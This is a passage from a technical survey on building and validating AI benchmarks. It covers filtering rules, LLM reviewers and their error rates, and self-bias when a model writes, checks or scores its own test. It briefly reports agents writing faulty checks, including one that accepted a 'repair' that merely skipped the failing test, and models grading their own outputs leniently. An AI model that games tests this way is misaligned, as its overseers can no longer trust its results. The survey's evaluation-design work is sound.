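Suppose eight generators each write a question about how much of the drug the nurse gave in the wrong-dose report, and one of them also writes a question about which alert the nurse overlooked. Removing duplicates leaves two questions, with weights of 8 and 1. A model that answers only the first correctly scores 50% without weights and 89% with them. The size of a cluster partly reflects how many generators used the same fact, possibly because it was the easiest to turn into a question. A builder who wants a difficult test should probably leave the weights out.

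DBSCAN can also put two rather different questions into one cluster if a chain of similar questions connects them. Even questions that match directly can have different answers. "What dose did the nurse give at noon?" and "What dose did the nurse give at midnight?" may well have a similarity above 0.9, and the program would discard one of them because it compares only the questions. An easy safeguard is to compare the answers within each cluster and send any conflict to a person, who can decide whether the questions differ in meaning or one of the answers is wrong.

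### Quotations that must appear in the source

A generator that has to support its answer with quotations may invent them, so a program should look for each one in the source. An exact search would reject many good items over a missing comma or a stray line break. *YourBench* uses a fuzzy match instead. For a quotation $c_i$ and a source passage $c$, the program finds the stretch of text $s$ in the passage that gives the highest value of

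$$\text{PartialRatio}(c_i, c) = \max_{s \subseteq c} \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(c_i, s)}{|c_i| + |s|}$$

Here $|c_i|$ and $|s|$ are lengths in characters, and LCS is the largest number of characters that the two texts share in the same order, ignoring any gaps. The result is 1 for a perfect copy. An item's score is the average over its $N_c$ quotations:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i=1}^{N_c} \text{PartialRatio}(c_i, c)$$

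The program keeps the item if the score is above 0.85. An item without quotations scores 0.

Suppose the passage from the wrong-dose report consists of one sentence, "The nurse gave the patient 50 mg at noon."

| Quotation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gave the patient 50 mg at noon | 1.00 | passes |
| gave the patient 5 mg at noon | 0.98 | passes |
| gave the patient 50 mg at noon and ignored an alert | 0.74 | fails |

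The second quotation has 29 characters, all of which appear in order in a 30-character stretch of the passage, so its score is $2 \times 29 / (29 + 30) = 0.98$. It passes even though the missing zero makes the dose ten times too small. The third has 51 characters, of which only 30 match, so it scores $2 \times 30 / (51 + 30) = 0.74$, and the program correctly rejects the invented ending.

Another appendix of *YourBench* instead defines the match by the longest unbroken run of shared characters. Read literally, that formula gives the quotation with the wrong dose a score of only 0.62 and rejects it. With either formula, a rule that every number in a quotation must match the source exactly is worth adding.

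Averaging can also let a bad quotation pass when it appears alongside a good one. An item with both the perfect quotation and the one with the invented ending scores 0.87 and passes. Applying the threshold to the lowest-scoring quotation instead of the average would prevent this.

Even an exact quotation may not support the answer. Suppose the generator asks why the patient received the wrong dose, answers that the nurse misread the label and quotes the sentence above. The item scores 1.00, but the sentence doesn't mention a label. The formula doesn't use the question or the answer, so it can't detect this problem. That may be one reason human raters still found invalid questions after *YourBench*'s filtering. A person or a reviewing model has to check whether a quotation supports an answer.

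### Objects, quantities and permitted actions

Rules can test much more if the scenario is available as structured data. In the 2026 version of *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues built text-based simulations in which agents have to work out from their surroundings what a task requires, such as a cloth to remove a stain or a partner to help move a heavy cabinet. Each scenario lists the rooms, the objects and their weights, the tools, and what each agent can lift. A program can therefore check whether the objects in a task exist and whether the available tools permit the necessary actions.

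Language models generated 2,100 candidates. The program looked for five types of error and tried to correct them automatically.

| Error | Share of errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Object name doesn't match the scene | 32.4% | 91% |
| Impossible spatial arrangement | 28.7% | 85% |
| Tool doesn't allow the action | 23.1% | 89% |
| Contradictory state of an object | 10.3% | 94% |
| Other logical errors | 5.5% | 62% |

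Overall, the program corrected 87.6% of the errors it detected. The share of scenarios it repaired may be different, because one scenario can contain several errors and some errors may go undetected. When a task named an object that wasn't in the scene, the program substituted a similar name, which makes the item consistent but may change which object the task is about.

Wang and colleagues rejected 14.1% of the candidates because the program couldn't correct them, which left 1,804 for human review. Two trained reviewers read each scenario, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. They accepted 1,518 and rejected the other 15.9%, which had passed the rules but still had problems. Ambiguous instructions accounted for 37.2% of these rejections, tasks with no solution for 31.6%, and physical contradictions for 22.4%.

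Better rules could have caught some of the scenarios that reviewers rejected. In one, the task was supposed to require two agents, but the cabinet weighed 30 kg and one agent could carry it alone. A program can easily compare an object's weight with an agent's carrying limit. The reviewers also rejected complex tasks more often, accepting 91% of the simplest type and 76% of the most complex. This kind of filtering makes a benchmark easier unless the initial set includes extra complex tasks to make up for the loss.

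Finally, an agent with complete knowledge of each scene tried to solve the remaining scenarios in the simulator. Wang and colleagues removed 18 that had no working solution after three attempts, leaving 1,500.

This last step proves that a task is solvable under the simulator's rules, but those rules can be wrong. In one published run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 controls two agents that can each lift 9 kg. Together they carry a 100 kg genome sequencer to a storage vault, and the simulator counts the task as completed. It evidently requires a second agent for a heavy object without checking whether the two can lift it together. Replaying the solution can't reveal this mistake, because the replay follows the same rule.

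### Answers computed from a formal structure

A builder can avoid many errors in the answer key by having a program compute it. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) did this for 265 workplace scenarios that test whether AI agents misuse private information. They used regulations and official procedures to write rules for nine kinds of decision, such as whether a drone flight can go ahead. A program lists every possible combination of the relevant facts, removes impossible ones and applies the rules to the rest.

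One of the decisions is where a hospital patient should go next. The table shows a simplified version with three facts. Its second and fourth rows are assumptions added for illustration.

| Clinically stable? | Walks unaided? | Support at home? | Correct decision | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Stay in hospital | Stability |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Home without services | Stability, walking |
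| Yes | No | Yes | Home with health services | All three |
| Yes | No | No | Rehabilitation centre | All three |

The four rows cover all eight combinations. A program can confirm that every decision is possible and that every fact affects the decision in at least one case. It also finds the smallest set of facts that settles each case. If the patient is unstable, for example, an agent has no reason to ask about their home life. The program then puts the facts into messages from colleagues, using human-written phrases, and adds private details and distractions.

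This method guarantees that the key follows the rules, but one mistake in the rules can affect all 25 to 35 scenarios of that kind. Gupta and colleagues therefore used two models, Qwen3.6-27B and gpt-oss-120b, to check for problems in the rules and the material around them, and a person decided what to change. To test this procedure, they planted 105 mistakes in the material for the drone decision. At least one of the models detected 83% of the easy mistakes but only 60% of the hard ones, such as an incorrect regulatory limit.

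The method also leaves out some realistic cases. The program keeps a combination only if exactly one smallest set of facts settles it. Suppose the rules require a patient to stay in hospital if they are unstable or an important test result is outstanding. For a patient with both problems, either fact alone is enough to decide, so the program drops the case. Real patients often have more than one problem, so a test built this way would leave many of them out.

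People don't always agree with the computed labels either. Gupta and colleagues asked annotators whether each piece of information was appropriate to use in a decision, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.5% of 599 pieces. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority would have allowed information that the benchmark forbids. An agent with ordinary human standards would therefore score somewhat lower than most people would think it deserved.

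### Running the item

A builder can also run models on the items and apply rules to the results. After eight models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2, took the BloomQA test, its builders looked for practices on which the models did worse than random guessing. They found five in dietetics, one in caregiving and none in teaching. Scores below chance may mean the answer key is wrong or the stories are misleading. Removing these practices changed the models' estimated scores by at most 6.2 percentage points and did not change their ranking.

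Running code as a check matters most for software items, where a builder can test the answer directly. In *BenchMeUp* (October 2026), Bouzenia and Pradel used Claude Opus 5 to find material and plan the work, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to build the items. When an agent reported that a step was finished, a checking program reran the agent's scripts in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from earlier work. For a bug-repair item, the test had to fail on the broken software, pass on the repaired version, and fail again after the checking program removed the repair. The item also had to reject an empty answer.

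Of the 198 finished items, 108 had failed at least one of these reruns during construction, most often because they relied on something the agent had installed or left behind, and the agents then corrected them. A builder who had trusted the agents' reports would have kept many items that didn't work on other computers.

But the agents also wrote the checks, and rerunning a faulty check gives the same faulty result. When Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 items by hand, they found six in which the command that makes the final decision missed special cases. One such command accepted a "repair" that only marked the failing test to be skipped. In two other items, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report, and in another, the test examined code unrelated to the reported problem.

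Bouzenia and Pradel conclude that "validity beyond execution still needs to be checked". New rules can catch some of the remaining faults. For example, a program can easily check that the test ran, or that the description matches the original report word for word. It is much harder to write a rule that checks whether a test is related to the reported problem, because that requires understanding both the test and the problem.

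## Review by a language model

Fixed rules can check that a quotation is exact, but not that it supports the answer, because they can't judge meaning. Most builders therefore also use a language model as a reviewer. The reviewer lets some bad items through and rejects some good ones, so the builder has to find out how often it makes each mistake.

### What the reviewer has to judge

A reviewer that checks an item against its source document needs to know how strictly the two must agree. In the medical benchmark of November 2026, Bergamaschi and colleagues set two standards. A model that checks the records extracted from a monograph must flag any drug, dose or test that the monograph doesn't mention, even if it is medically correct. A model that checks a finished scenario must allow invented details, such as the patient's age and blood pressure, as long as they don't conflict with the guidance,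 but the management plan must still come entirely from the monograph. If the reviewer applied the stricter standard to scenarios, it would reject almost all of them, because a monograph doesn't describe individual patients.

Each item must also be internally consistent. *CyberMaskQA* (Gaddi, Noh and colleagues, 2026) presents multiple-choice questions about the logs and security policies of invented organizations. One generated log placed a contractor in Berlin but gave internet addresses that didn't fit that location. Noticing this requires rough knowledge of where such addresses belong. Other logs had placeholder usernames, which don't contradict anything but make the situation less believable. Plausibility needs its own check because a consistent scenario can still describe something that would hardly ever happen.

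An item may also test something other than what its label indicates. One of the medical scenarios is about investigations for a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula. Gemini 3.8 Flash, working from the section on investigations, ordered every required scan but left out the antibiotics that were also in the reference answer, so the item partly tested treatment. An item's wording can have a similar effect. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing harmful tools when their names sounded harmful, and 59.3% when the tools had innocent names but the same descriptions and warnings. With the harmful-sounding names, the items partly measured whether the model recognized a suspicious name.

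Finally, a scenario that tests behaviour has to give the tested model a real choice. Each *PropensityBench* scenario has a safe tool and a harmful one, and the agent learns that either can complete the task. During the test, however, every valid call to the safe tool returns an error message attributing the failure to the system behind the tool. A reviewer who reads only the tool descriptions would think that both tools work, but the agent soon finds that it must choose between using the harmful tool and leaving the job unfinished. In one *ForesightSafety-SAGE* scenario, by contrast, a summary lists a building as having passed its inspections, but the original records show that a fire-safety reinspection is pending. The agent can still do the job properly by keeping the permit open and asking a supervisor for confirmation.

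The tested model also needs enough information to recognize the bad option. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents IMPRESS, a set of scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful, so any harmful action is the model's own decision. In its short example, an overwhelmed hospital is waiting for an AI system to summarize patient records, and the system can either summarize them itself or upload them to an external service. Uploading counts as leaking sensitive data, but the example doesn't specify whether the hospital has approved the service. If it has, uploading might be reasonable. A reviewer should return such an item and ask for the missing rule.

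### How many faults get through

Suppose 20% of candidates are faulty, and the reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are faulty and 60 of those pass. Of the 800 good ones, 720 pass. The builder keeps 780 items, of which 60, or 7.7%, are faulty. In general, if $f$ is the share of faulty candidates, $c$ the share of them that the reviewer catches and $r$ the share of good candidates that it rejects, then

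$$\text{faulty share of kept items} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

A builder can estimate $c$ by planting errors. Gaddi and colleagues did this before using a model to review 260 questions written largely by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They altered ten entries so that the question, answer or explanation was wrong. They chose Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer because it caught all ten errors, while GPT-5.2 Instant missed three.

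Ten planted errors are too few to show that a reviewer is reliable, because a reviewer that catches only 75% of errors would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A reviewer that rejected everything would also catch all ten, so the builder should mix in sound items and count the false alarms. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a generator's own errors, which tend to sound plausible.

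*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) provides the data to estimate both rates on natural errors. Its items are pairs of conversations between a customer-service agent and a simulated user, so the rates may not carry over to questions written from documents. For each pair, the agent was instructed to do better in one conversation than in the other on a criterion such as friendliness. The label names the conversation that should be better, and it is wrong if the instruction didn't have the intended effect. A reviewing model picks the better conversation without seeing the label, and the pair is kept only if the model's choice matches the label.

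Three people judged each of 150 pairs, and their majority agreed with the label on 110 (73.3%). The first reviewer, Nemotron Lightning 3.5, removed 22 of the 40 pairs with wrong labels (55%) and 14 of the 110 with right ones (13%), which raised agreement with the human majority to 84.2% among the remaining pairs. These figures treat the majority as correct, but the three people were unanimous on only about half of the pairs, so some of the reviewer's apparent mistakes may have been human errors.

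### More than one reviewer

A builder can have several models review each item, then either reject it if any model objects or follow the majority. The table applies both rules to the 1,000 candidates above, assuming that all reviewers have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

| Design | Items kept | Good items lost | Faulty share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 780 | 80 | 7.7% |
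| Two, either can veto | 666 | 152 | 2.7% |
| Three, majority decides | 821 | 22 | 5.3% |
| Three, any can veto | 589 | 217 | 0.9% |

A majority vote of three reviewers loses fewer good items than a single reviewer and lets fewer faulty ones through. Letting any one reviewer veto an item removes more faults but also discards many more good items, which is acceptable if candidates are easy to generate and the good ones are interchangeable.

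In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Chang and colleagues gave the 114 surviving pairs to a second model, gpt-oss-120b, which could also reject pairs. It removed ten more, but the human majority had agreed with the label in eight of them. Agreement rose only from 84.2% to 84.6%. If the second reviewer had caught 55% of the remaining faults, as the first did, it would have removed about ten of the 18 wrong labels, but it removed two. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the faults that remain after one review are hard for a model to detect. The generator and the reviewer can also miss the same faults.

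Giving the reviewers different tasks may therefore help more than asking the same question again. Bergamaschi and colleagues have a model check each scenario twice, first against the extracted record that the generator worked from, then against the monograph. If the record contains a wrong dose, a scenario that repeats it can pass the first check, but the second may catch the mistake.

### Sending items back for rewriting

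Rejecting an item discards its good parts too, so many builders return it to the generator with a list of faults. In the medical benchmark, the two to four scenarios for each guideline item must differ. For example, one might be a textbook case and another might have subtle symptoms. The reviewer makes its two comparisons after the rule-based checks.

For a treatment scenario, the reviewer must check that the patient fits only one path. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an unstable patient needs a controlled electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable outpatient receives drugs. If the scenario leaves it unclear whether the patient is stable, both answers are defensible and the reviewer should object. It also looks for contraindications that the reference plan ignores and for wording that gives away the answer. Each objection includes the fault's severity, type and location,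 and a suggested correction. The generator then tries again, up to five times.

Scenarios that pass can go through one more rewrite, which replaces vague phrases such as "high fever" with a measured temperature and makes sure that every medicine has a matching diagnosis. Any rewrite can introduce a new fault, so a builder who copies this step should compare the scenarios with the source again. In total, 32,621 scenarios passed every check without a warning. From these, Bergamaschi and colleagues drew a balanced set of 3,200 for the benchmark and 200 for a study with physicians.

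A loop like this can also wear the reviewer down. Suppose a document is so unclear that the generator can write only faulty items from it, and each has a 30% chance of slipping past the reviewer. With one attempt and five retries, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.7^6 = 0.88$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 documents are like this and the other 800 always give good items, 10% of which the reviewer wrongly rejects. With one attempt per document, 7.7% of the kept items are faulty, as before. With six attempts, nearly all of the 800 good documents end up with an accepted item, but so do about 176 of the bad ones. The faulty share rises to 18%, almost as high as without a reviewer.

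The calculation assumes that the generator does not use the objections to improve its next attempt and that the reviewer judges each attempt independently. If the objections lead to real corrections, the loop improves the test. If faults occur at random and any document can produce a good item on the next attempt, retries leave the faulty share at 7.7%. The builder can tell which case applies by recording how many attempts each item took and having people separately check the items accepted on later attempts.

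Chang and colleagues retried each failed pair up to twice, without feedback. The share that passed fell from 68.4% on the first attempt to 45.4% on the second and 35.8% on the third. Some combinations of task and criterion were evidently harder than others, since the share would have stayed about the same if failures were due only to chance. The retries supplied 230 of the final 1,000 pairs. People had checked only first attempts, so the 84.6% agreement may be too optimistic for those 230.

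### The physician study

Nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience after residency, split the 200 medical scenarios set aside for them. For each scenario, one physician wrote a plan using any references except AI, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. Gemini 3 Flash had searched the web and combined four drafts to produce its recommendation. The grading model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave its top score to 50.5% of the original plans and 70.0% of the revised ones. In scenarios that called for a specialist, the share rose from 30.2% to 60.4%.

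The revised plans were more complete, but it is less clear that they were better for patients. Thorough plans score higher against the reference answers, and most of the revisions added tests, treatments or referrals. More than half of the scenarios required hospital or specialist care, which was outside the physicians' usual work. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

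The physicians also helped calibrate the grading model. They saw the reference answer and an early version of the model's rating for each AI plan, then confirmed or corrected the rating. After Bergamaschi and colleagues adjusted the grading instructions, the model matched the physicians' ratings on 178 of the 200 plans, or 89%. The physicians gave 158 plans the top score, so a grader that always gave the top score would already have matched 79%. Of the 42 plans that the physicians marked down, the model gave 13 the top score. The researchers measured agreement on the same 200 plans they had used to adjust the instructions, so it may be lower on new ones.

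None of this measures how many scenarios are faulty, because the physicians rated plans and specialists did not audit the scenarios one by one. Bergamaschi and colleagues did find a few errors left over from extracting the treatment trees, and occasional scenarios in which the care setting was ambiguous.

Giving the tested model the source provides better evidence about the scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.1% on the 3,200 scenarios without the source, 92.4% with the complete monograph and 96.2% with only the relevant extracted section. If many reference answers contradicted the monographs, a model given the monograph would be unlikely to score so high. The 92.4% is more convincing than the 96.2% because a mistake in an extracted section could appear in both the reference answer and the text given to the model. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, so the result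 might be less favourable with other models.

### Why retention doesn't show quality

In the example with 1,000 candidates, the reviewer keeps 78% and reduces the faulty share from 20% to 7.7%. A reviewer that rejected 22% of candidates at random would also keep 78%, but the faulty share would stay at 20%. The retention rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a reviewer is useful.

Sometimes the builder fixes the retention rate in advance. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 wrote 100 candidates for each of 16 kinds of risk, Claude Opus 4.7 scored them, and a program kept 60 for each kind, with limits on how many could share a similar theme or setting. The 60% retention rate therefore doesn't measure the quality of the candidates. Chen and colleagues remove duplicates and low-quality scenarios in the same step. Low retention after such a step can mean that the generator made many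 mistakes, or only that it produced many duplicates.

Rejecting candidates can also undo the balance between domains. Suppose the builder of the invented test generates 50 candidates per domain, and the reviewer keeps 90% in software, 84% in health, 80% in finance and 50% in energy. The test shrinks from 200 items to 152, and energy's share falls from 25% to 16%.

The builder can restore the balance by generating another 50 energy candidates, but first has to find out why so many failed. If the reviewer catches 70% of faults and rejects 10% of good items in every domain, a domain where a share $f$ of the items is faulty has a retention rate of $0.9 - 0.6f$, so the builder can calculate $f$ from the retention rate.

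| Domain | Kept out of 50 | Faulty share of candidates | Faulty share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 45 | 0% | 0% |
| Health | 42 | 10% | 4% |
| Finance | 40 | 17% | 6% |
| Energy | 25 | 67% | 40% |

On this reading, topping up the energy domain to 50 items would put about 20 faulty ones into the test. But the reviewer may instead know less about energy and have rejected half of a good set, in which case none of the 25 accepted items is faulty. Both explanations produce the same counts, so someone who knows the domain has to read some of the rejected items to tell which is right.

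In Chang and colleagues' results, the share of pairs that reviewers kept was an unreliable guide to label quality. In the sample that people checked, the two reviewers kept 84% of pairs on friendliness, 72% on whether the agent solved the customer's problem and 52% on clarity. Among the pairs they kept, the human majority agreed with 93% of the labels on friendliness, 78% on problem-solving and 81% on clarity. The reviewers rejected the most pairs on clarity, yet people agreed with the remaining labels at least as often as with those on problem-solving. With only 26 to 42 remaining pairs per criterion, the difference between 78% and 81% could easily be chance.

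### Checking the reviewer's work by hand

The two human reviewers each rated 160 *ForesightSafety-SAGE* scenarios from 1 to 5 on their risk label, realism and tools. A rating passed if it was at least 3 on all three. Of the 320 ratings, 307 (95.9%) passed, and the reviewers reached the same verdict on 147 scenarios (91.9%).

The high agreement is misleading because the two people never failed the same scenario. They gave 13 failing ratings in total and disagreed on 13 scenarios, and each disagreement involves exactly one failing rating. They would have agreed about as often if they had assigned their failing ratings at random. The study is reasonable evidence that few of these scenarios are obviously bad, but it doesn't reliably identify which ones are.

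The choice of scenarios may also have helped. The sample consisted of ten scenarios per kind of risk, picked by their order after filtering rather than at random. If that order followed the reviewer's scores, people saw the scenarios it had scored highest. The sample also included no rejected scenarios, so it can't show how many good ones the reviewer rejected.

*PropensityBench* lists all 979 of its scenarios as human-evaluated. Checking by hand is especially valuable there because the builders combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure to get 5,874 tasks, so a fault in one scenario can affect six tasks. Gaddi and colleagues also had people check all 260 of their questions, starting with those that Gemini had flagged. Where a question relied on a standard, they compared the answer with the original text. They found questions with several plausible answers and others in which the correct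 option was noticeably longer than the rest. They corrected the faulty questions and removed ten.

A builder with too many items for that can have people judge a random sample of accepted items and another of rejected items, without telling them which is which. In the example with 1,000 candidates, 80 of the 220 rejected items were good. A sample of 50 rejected items should therefore contain about 18 good ones, and a sample of 50 accepted items should contain about four faulty ones. The builder can estimate both of the reviewer's error rates from those two counts and the total numbers of items accepted and rejected.

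## When the same model writes, checks and takes the test

Benchmark builders often use one model, usually the strongest they have, for several jobs. The model that generates the scenarios may also review them, take the test or score the answers. These combinations cause different errors, so it helps to consider each separately.

### Reviewing its own items

The reviewer in the last section's example caught 70% of faulty items. Suppose the generator reviews its own items instead and catches only 30%, because whatever led it to make a mistake also leads it to miss the mistake. It still rejects 10% of good items. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are faulty. The generator rejects 60 of these and 80 of the 800 good items, so it discards more good items than faulty ones. Of the 860 items it keeps, 140 (about 16%) are faulty, compared with 7.7% for the better reviewer and 20% with no review.

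Planted errors may not reveal the problem, because a model can be good at spotting mistakes that it would never make itself.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to generate its 158 tasks and to check them. In each task, two to four AI agents negotiate for people who have something to hide. For example, a team leader wants more computer chips but shouldn't reveal that the team could manage with fewer by working overtime. The model expanded hand-written examples into full tasks, with private information for each agent and conditions for success. It also checked every stage, including whether contradictions between the agents made a task impossible.

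Five people then rated how solvable the same 25 randomly chosen tasks were, giving an average of 4.3 out of 5. Only Claude checked the other 133 tasks. This matters because an impossible task counts as a failure by the tested agents, which completed only about 30% of the tasks.

A new version of *MAGPIE* four months later (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and review 200 tasks. This time people also reviewed the tasks that the model had accepted, and each task came with a note describing one possible solution. The note makes human review much easier, since checking a solution against the conditions takes less work than finding one.

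### Taking its own test

Writing a test does not always give a model a large advantage on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of MAGPIE, but did worst of the four tested models at sorting its information into private and shareable. It marked 43.6% of the private information as shareable, compared with 25.2% for GPT-4o and 10.2% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly on the test it had written. Even with explicit instructions about what to keep private, it revealed 50.7% of the private information at least in part. Of the five models tested, only GPT-4 did worse.

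These results don't rule out self-bias, because Claude and Gemini might have done even worse on a test by someone else. To measure self-bias, a builder needs a second test and some other models for comparison. Yuan and colleagues divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, once on the model's own test and once on a human-written test, and subtract:

$$B(M) = \frac{a_{\text{own}}(M)}{\bar{a}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}(M)}{\bar{a}_{\text{human}}}$$

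Here $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\bar{a}$ is the reference average on the same test. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own test, where the reference average is 0.70, and 0.60 on a human test, where the average is 0.56. Its self-bias is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.70} - \frac{0.60}{0.56} = 1.1429 - 1.0714 \approx 0.071$$

The model scored 20 points higher on its own test, mostly because that test was easier for every model. Without self-bias it would have scored 0.75 there ($1.0714 \times 0.70$), so self-bias added about five points.

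The measure can miss self-bias on very easy tests. If the reference average on the model's own test were 0.95, even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 1.053, and the measured self-bias would be slightly negative.

Yuan and colleagues measured self-bias in 2025 for seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are now far behind the best. Each model wrote questions from a description of the task, without source documents. The human tests were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

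Some of the models had probably seen the human tests during training. A statistical check found signs of this for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such a model scores too high on the human test, which lowers its measured self-bias and can make it negative. The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models because the same seven models served as the reference group. One model's inflated score on the human test lowers the relative scores of the others, so the errors should cancel out in the average.

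### Why wrong answer keys matter most

A model might do well on a test it wrote because the test covers subjects it is good at, because the questions are worded in its own style, or because the answer key contains its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues estimated each effect by taking only the subjects, only the wording or only the answer key from the model and the rest from people.

| Cause | Questions and answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
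|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions, the model's key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | The model's questions reworded, human key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | Human questions reworded by the model, human key | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels make up 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The three effects add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so they overlap and the percentages are only rough.

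The "human" wording and answer key in the second row came from OpenAI's o3-mini, because hiring people for every setting was impractical. If o3-mini shares some mistakes with GPT-4o, for example, GPT-4o's self-bias from question domain will be overestimated. The estimate for wrong labels doesn't have this problem because it used human questions and compared the model's key with the human one.

The example with 860 kept items shows how large the effect of wrong labels can be. Suppose all 140 faulty items have a wrong answer in the key, and two models each get 80% of the sound items right. One of them is the generator, which repeats its own wrong answer on 70% of the faulty items. The other gives that answer on only 10%. The generator then scores 78% and the other 69%, although they are equally good. With the better reviewer, which let only 60 faulty items through, the gap would be about five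 points instead of ten.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-labelling raises scores on average. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If each of $T$ models supplies its own key, the average expected accuracy is $E_1$. If the key comes from one of the $T$ models at random, it is $E_2$. Adding up over every pair of models, the difference is

$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{1}{T^2} \sum_{i<j} \sum_{y} \bigl(p_i(y) - p_j(y)\bigr)^2 \ge 0$$

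Suppose two models answer either X or Y, and one picks X 90% of the time while the other picks it 20% of the time. Scored against their own answer keys, they average 0.82 and 0.68, for a mean of 0.75. If the key comes from either model at random, the mean falls to about 0.51. None of these scores depends on which answer is correct. Self-labelling rewards a model for being consistent, and this advantage disappears only if all the models choose each answer at the same rate.

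For tests based on documents, the generator's advantage should depend on how it finds the answer. If it misreads a passage, it may not repeat the mistake when it later answers from memory. But if it fills a gap from its training, as with the reassurance about the pacemaker, it will probably fill it the same way when it takes the test. Behavioural scenarios carry more risk, because the generator has to decide for itself which action is right. Holding out whole documents doesn't reduce this risk, because the same model can still write the answer key, as it did for Tice and colleagues' withheld textbook questions.

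### Mixing several generators

SILENCER combines several remedies. Each generator first lists features that the questions could vary in, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, and then merges its list with the others' to broaden the subjects. Once the questions are written, randomly chosen generators reword them to mix the styles. All the generators then answer each question, and the one that wrote it receives their answers and reasoning before choosing the final label.

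The fourth remedy combines the separate tests into one. If $x^i$ is the list of all the models' scores on generator $i$'s test and $\bar{x}$ is the weighted average of these lists, generator $i$'s share of the final test is proportional to

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{corr}(x^i, \bar{x})\bigr) + 10^{-6}$$

The shares start out equal, and a program recalculates the average and the shares until they stop changing. A test whose scores disagree with those of the other tests ends up supplying fewer items. The method needs no human-written test, but if most generators make the same mistake, it favours them over a generator that avoids it.

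The table shows results for one method of writing questions. $B$ is the average self-bias, and $r$ is the correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated test and on a human one.

| Method | Mathematics $B$ | $r$ | Language $B$ | $r$ | Common sense $B$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 | 0.110 | 0.65 |
| First three remedies | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 | 0.093 | 0.66 |
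| Plus equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Plus adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.81 |

Across these three tasks and two methods of writing questions, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The reference group included nine models that had written no questions, so the improvement probably reflects better questions and labels as well as less self-bias.

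Pooling the tests reduced self-bias by far the most, and much of that reduction is dilution. A model that wrote a third of the items has its advantage only on that third, so a self-bias of 0.10 should shrink to about 0.03. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Adjusting the shares hardly helped with three generators (0.030), so a builder with only three models can use equal shares.

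Dilution works best if every tested model writes the same number of items. A model added later that wrote none would be at a small disadvantage. The builder could instead use generators that won't be tested, which is simpler but may mean excluding the best models from either writing the items or taking the test.

An answer key can have low self-bias and still contain errors. By o3-mini's assessment, the share of correct labels rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one label in ten was still wrong. These errors mostly no longer raised the score of the model that made them, but they still lowered the scores of models that answered correctly. The procedure used about 30% more tokens than ordinary generation.

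### Scoring its own answers

In the second version of MAGPIE, GPT-5 judged what private information the agents had leaked in their conversations. GPT-5 was also one of the tested models, and it scored best. With explicit instructions, it leaked 25.0% of the private information, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 in second place. GPT-5 may well leak less than the other models, or it may judge its own way of hinting at information more leniently. Scoring the same conversations with another model could show which.

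Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured how much self-bias comes from writing a test and how much from also scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each of six translation directions: into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and from English into Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text, and each model scored the translations of the texts it had written. The table shows each translator's average rank over the four directions into English, where 1 is best.

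| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure the bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude this is $1.123 - (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = -0.550$. Claude ranked last on both of the other models' tests, yet its lead on its own test was larger than either of the others had on theirs. Among the separate languages, the only exception was Kurdish, where Gemini showed no bias.

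To isolate the effect of writing, Xu and colleagues replaced the scoring model with MetricX-QE, an independent program that rates translations.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
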